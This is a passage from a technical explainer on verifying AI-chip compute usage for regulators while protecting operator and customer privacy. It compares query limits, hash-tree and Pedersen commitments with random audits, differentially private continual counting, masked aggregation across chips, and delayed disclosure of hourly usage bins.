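If the chip spent its first 30 days in a box, the first 720 hourly bins are zero. The 30-day total that starts one hour later then reveals bin 721, the one after that reveals bin 722, and so on. With all 43,111 overlapping 30-day totals, a verifier could reconstruct all five years of hourly bins.

Asking only for the total from the busiest 30 days leaks less, but during a chip's first 30 days of use that answer equals its lifetime total. A verifier who asked every hour could subtract each answer from the next to get every hourly bin for that month. Yes-or-no answers about whether a bin exceeds a limit can also leak its value if the verifier may choose the limit. An hourly bin holds one of about 3.6 million values, so 22 questions that each halve the remaining range are enough to find it.

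The exact total for a window from time a to time b is C(b) − C(a), so a verifier can add and subtract totals to calculate the computing done in other windows. If each time is drawn as a point and each total as a line between two points, the verifier can do this for any two points connected by a path of lines. The chip could therefore store the start and end times of the windows it has already reported and reject any request that would connect two points less than four weeks apart. Allowing only whole calendar months has the same effect and is easier to check.

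Outside knowledge can reveal totals that the chip hasn't disclosed. If the verifier knows from a repair record that the chip was off for a week, it knows that week's total is zero without asking. A customer also knows its own use. The limit on questions should leave some margin for such knowledge.

Someone will eventually want to change the list of permitted questions. Petrie and Aarne propose that a guarantee processor accept new firmware only if a set number of named parties have signed it. If the regulator and the operators both had to sign, neither side could widen the list alone.

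### Committing to the bins and opening a few

The chip can also publish a commitment, a short value that fixes every count without revealing any of them. The operator keeps the history and reveals particular bins when the verifier asks. The verifier checks those bins against the commitment, and the check fails if any of them has changed since the chip published it.

A hash tree is the usual way to do this for a long list:

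1. The chip joins each bin's count to a secret random number and hashes the two together. Without the random number, an outsider could hash all 3.6 million possible counts and see which one matched.
2. It hashes these values in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one 32-byte value remains, called the root.
3. It signs the root and sends it to the verifier.
4. To open a bin, the operator supplies the count, its random number and the neighbouring hash at each level of the tree. The verifier recalculates the root and compares it with the signed one.

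Five years contain about 43,800 hourly bins. That number is between 2¹⁵ and 2¹⁶, so the tree has 16 levels of pairing, and opening one bin takes at most 16 hashes, or 512 bytes. Opening a month of consecutive bins takes at most 30 hashes, because the verifier can calculate all the hashes inside the month from the bins. The chip would sign a new root regularly, perhaps every day, because an operator could rewrite any bins that no signed root yet covered.

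The verifier can choose bins at random and ask the operator to explain the work in each, for example with customer records or by repeating part of it. If k of the n bins contain work the operator can't honestly explain, and the verifier opens m, the chance of finding at least one is

P = 1 − (n−k choose m) / (n choose m)

When m is small compared with n, this is close to 1 − (1 − k/n)ᵐ. The table gives the number of bins a verifier must open for a 90 per cent chance, with n = 43,830.

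| Hours of unexplained work | Bins to open | Share of the history disclosed |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | 39,447 | 90% |
| 24 | 4,010 | 9% |
| 696 (29 days) | 144 | 0.3% |

Random checks therefore suit a search for long runs but are almost useless for finding a single hour. They also need to reveal only a little about any one chip. The verifier could open one hour on each of 144 different chips if all 10,000 took part in the 29-day run, or on each of 483 if only 3,000 did. The operator must commit to the bins before learning which hours the verifier will open, and must not be able to predict them.

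Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* applies the same method, in which the operator commits to a record and is later challenged on it, to a much richer record. Devices on a data centre's network cables would hash the traffic that enters and leaves groups of AI servers. The verifier would receive only the hashes, while the operator kept the traffic or the means to reproduce it. Later, the verifier would pick hashes at random, and the operator would feed the matching data into an isolated set of computers inside its own building. At least three separate systems, including one trusted by the operator, one by the verifier and one by a third party, would repeat the work, compare results and release only an agreed verdict.

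The same room could process compute bins. The operator would enter every chip's bins, the computers would check them against the signed roots, and the verifier would learn only whether the fleet's busiest 30 days had exceeded the limit. This would solve the problem of adding up the chips' separate maximums. A malicious device could still leak one bit by deliberately causing a fault, so Cankaya wants both sides to agree on a maximum rate of faults.

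Cankaya argues for occasional checks on the grounds that a government in a treaty would want to keep any cheating secret. It has no reason to cheat if the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from getting caught exceeds the expected gain. If that loss is ten times the gain from a secret run, any chance of detection above 10 per cent is enough. Deterrence fails if the operator can blame every mismatch on a malfunction, so the parties need an agreed way to trace errors to their cause.

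Cankaya is sceptical of meters between rival states because total training compute reveals too little about what a developer is doing, and because neither state can be sure the other's chips contain no hidden flaws. Nuclear arms-control researchers tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple circuits. A counter with a hashing circuit is far simpler than an AI chip, but it would have to be on the AI chip and take its signals from it. A commitment, like a signature, can't show that the count was correct.

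The network design should cost less than 10 per cent of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent. Cankaya thinks engineers could assemble it from existing kinds of components in weeks or months, but the design is a working draft, and some parts still need to be built and tested. Committing to bins alone would cost much less, since any security chip can easily hash a few bytes an hour.

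### Checking a sum without seeing its parts

A hash tree can't prove a monthly total unless the operator opens every bin in the month. An additive commitment can. The best-known kind, the Pedersen commitment, uses two public elements, g and h, of a mathematical group in which nobody can feasibly work out how one relates to the other. To commit to a count b, the chip picks a secret random number r and publishes

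K(b, r) = gᵇ · hʳ

Multiplying two commitments adds what is inside them:

K(b₁, r₁) · K(b₂, r₂) = K(b₁ + b₂, r₁ + r₂)

The verifier multiplies the month's 720 commitments. The operator then reveals the month's total and the sum of the 720 random numbers. If they match the product, the total is correct, and the verifier has seen none of the hourly counts. A verifier can check the fleet's total for a given hour in the same way, by multiplying the 10,000 chips' commitments for that hour.

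Each commitment takes about 32 bytes, four times the size of the bin it covers, so five years of hourly bins need 1.4 MB of commitments per chip, or 14 GB for the fleet. The chip has to create and sign the commitments, because an operator's software could commit to a negative count in one bin to cancel out real work in another. Opened sums leak in the same way as on-chip answers, so the verifier still shouldn't be able to ask for overlapping months.

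A zero-knowledge proof could hide even the total. It can show, for example, that committed numbers add up to less than 10²⁵ without revealing anything else about them. Some cryptocurrencies already use such proofs to hide payment amounts. Checking a whole AI workload this way is far harder, and Cankaya keeps it as a fallback until the technology matures. A large enough quantum computer could let an operator open a Pedersen commitment to a false count, but hash trees should remain secure.

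### Adding noise to the count

The methods so far release exact numbers. Another approach is to add random noise, chosen so that the published figures would look almost the same whether or not a particular customer had used the chips. Differential privacy makes "almost the same" precise. Take two histories that differ in one protected item, such as one customer's use of one chip for one hour. A method M is ε-differentially private if, for every set of possible outputs O,

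Pr[M(history 1) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(history 2) ∈ O]

With ε = ln 2 (about 0.69), removing the item can at most double or halve the probability of any output. A smaller ε gives more privacy. The noise usually follows a Laplace distribution centered at zero, with a standard deviation of √2·Δ/ε, where Δ is the most the protected item can change the published number.

For one chip and one hour, Δ is an hour of work at peak speed, or 3.6×10¹⁸ FLOP. The example calculations below use this chip-hour as their unit.

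Running totals are hard to protect with noise because each hour affects every later total. *Differential Privacy Under Continual Observation* (Dwork, Naor and colleagues, 2010) and *Private and Continual Release of Statistics* (Chan, Shi and Song, 2010) describe ways to publish such totals with an error that grows very slowly with the number of hours. The standard solution is a binary tree of partial sums. For eight hours, the tree holds noisy sums for each hour, each pair, each group of four and all eight. The total after seven hours is the sum for hours 1 to 4, plus hours 5 and 6, plus hour 7, so it contains three noise terms instead of seven. Each hour appears in only four partial sums, which limits how much noise each sum needs.

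*Improved Error Bounds for Pure Differentially Private Continual Counting via Matrix Factorization* (Arkhipov and Kalinin, 2026) replaces the tree with a numerically optimised set of weighted sums. This reduces the bound on the squared error for n bins from 2·(log₂n)³/ε² to 0.0778·(log₂n)³/ε², ignoring smaller terms. The table applies these formulas to 43,830 hourly bins with ε = ln 2.

| Method | Typical error in the five-year total (chip-hours) |
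|---|---:|
| Separate noise on every running total | 89,000 |
| Noise on every bin, then adding up | 427 |
| Binary tree | 124 |
| Arkhipov and Kalinin | 24 |

The error in the top row is twice the most computation a chip could do in five years. That method fails because privacy losses add up over published answers, so each of the 43,830 separate answers needs 43,830 times as much noise as a single answer would. With the tree, doubling the number of bins adds one level, so ten years of hourly bins would have only about 10 per cent more error than five.

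*The Binary Tree Mechanism is Optimal for Differentially Private Continual Counting* (Bairaktari, Dahl and Larsen, 2026) proved that the expected largest error over all the running totals must grow at least in proportion to (log n)²/ε, even for a method that is given the whole history before publishing anything. The binary tree mechanism already achieves that rate, so better methods can reduce the error only by a constant factor.

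An error of 24 chip-hours is 8.8×10¹⁹ FLOP, less than a thousandth of a per cent of the EU threshold. The error stays that small if one trusted device adds the noise to the fleet's total. If each of the 10,000 chips adds its own noise, the errors partly cancel, but the total is off by about 100 times as much, which is only 0.09 per cent of the threshold.

Hiding one hour may not help a customer much, however. Dwork and colleagues distinguish hiding a single event from hiding everything one user has done. A customer who uses a chip for a month can change 720 hourly bins, so hiding the whole month requires noise 720 times larger. The error in the fleet's total rises to 6.3×10²² FLOP, or 0.6 per cent of the threshold, which a verifier could accept. But if the customer rents 1,000 chips for the month, the error reaches 6.3×10²⁵ FLOP, six times the threshold.

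Publishing less often helps, but not enough. Even with only one published total per month, hiding that customer would require noise with a standard deviation of 5.3×10²⁴ FLOP, more than half the EU threshold. That noise would also hide a training run as large as the customer's usage. The method can therefore protect a hospital with one or two chips, but not a large AI developer.

The verifier has to trust the chip's random numbers, because an operator who could choose the noise could use it to lower the count. The chip must also give the same noisy answer whenever a query is repeated, because averaging 100 answers with fresh noise would cut the error to a tenth. The tree method needs very little memory. *Private Continual Counting of Unbounded Streams* (2025) notes that it has to keep only about log₂n partial sums at a time, which is 16 for this history.

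Dwork and colleagues also designed a counter that keeps noise in its internal memory, so that anyone who subpoenas or steals the memory learns little about any one event. A meter built that way could not produce the exact count for a bin in a dispute, so designers have to choose between this protection and a history that the operator can open later. Software for training models on private data already uses private counting, but nobody appears to have built it into an accelerator's compute meter.

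### Adding up chips before disclosure

Showing the verifier only a group's total FLOP count gives small customers some protection without adding noise. Petrie and Aarne suggest that some processors in a cluster could summarise the FLOP counts of whole groups, although their aim is to shorten the logs. The verifier would have to trust the processor that adds up the counts.

Chips can avoid relying on such a processor by masking their reports. Two chips agree on a secret random number, and one adds it to its hourly count while the other subtracts it. Each masked count looks random, but the two add up to the correct total. In a larger group, every chip shares masks with several others. If a chip fails, the masks it shared no longer cancel. At the failure rate Erben and colleagues give for 100,000 GPUs, about two would fail every hour, so the surviving chips would need a way to reconstruct the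 missing masks. Additive commitments could then confirm that each masked report started from the count its chip had committed to.

The groups also have to stay fixed. If a verifier gets the total for 10,000 chips and then for 9,999 of them, subtraction reveals the remaining chip's count.

### Delaying disclosure

Some information in a history loses its value over time. The start date of a training run is useful to a rival while the model is still secret, but much less so after its release. Petrie and Aarne suggest giving regulators access to detailed logs only after a set delay, or keeping the logs on site and opening them only after an incident, like an aircraft's flight recorder. A verifier could also reanalyse old logs with better software, so an operator who cheated would risk being caught by methods developed later.

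If a regulator receives hourly bins a year late, it learns about a 29-day run 11 months after the run ended. That may be soon enough to impose a fine, but it is too late to stop the developer from releasing the model. The chip could reduce this problem by immediately reporting whether its 30-day total had passed a limit, while still withholding the hourly bins for a year.

The operator must not be able to alter or lose the bins in the meantime. A signed root sent each day prevents undetected changes and takes only 32 bytes plus a signature. The retention period has to be longer than the delay. The operator can still delete the bins if they are in its own storage, but Cankaya would treat missing data as a failed challenge, which gives the operator a reason to keep good backups.

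Delay needs less new technology than the other methods, but it doesn't protect customers whose habits stay the same, as a hospital's might from one year to the next. If a record opens only after an incident, the operator and the verifier also have to agree beforehand on what counts as an incident, because a verifier who could declare one at will could read every bin.
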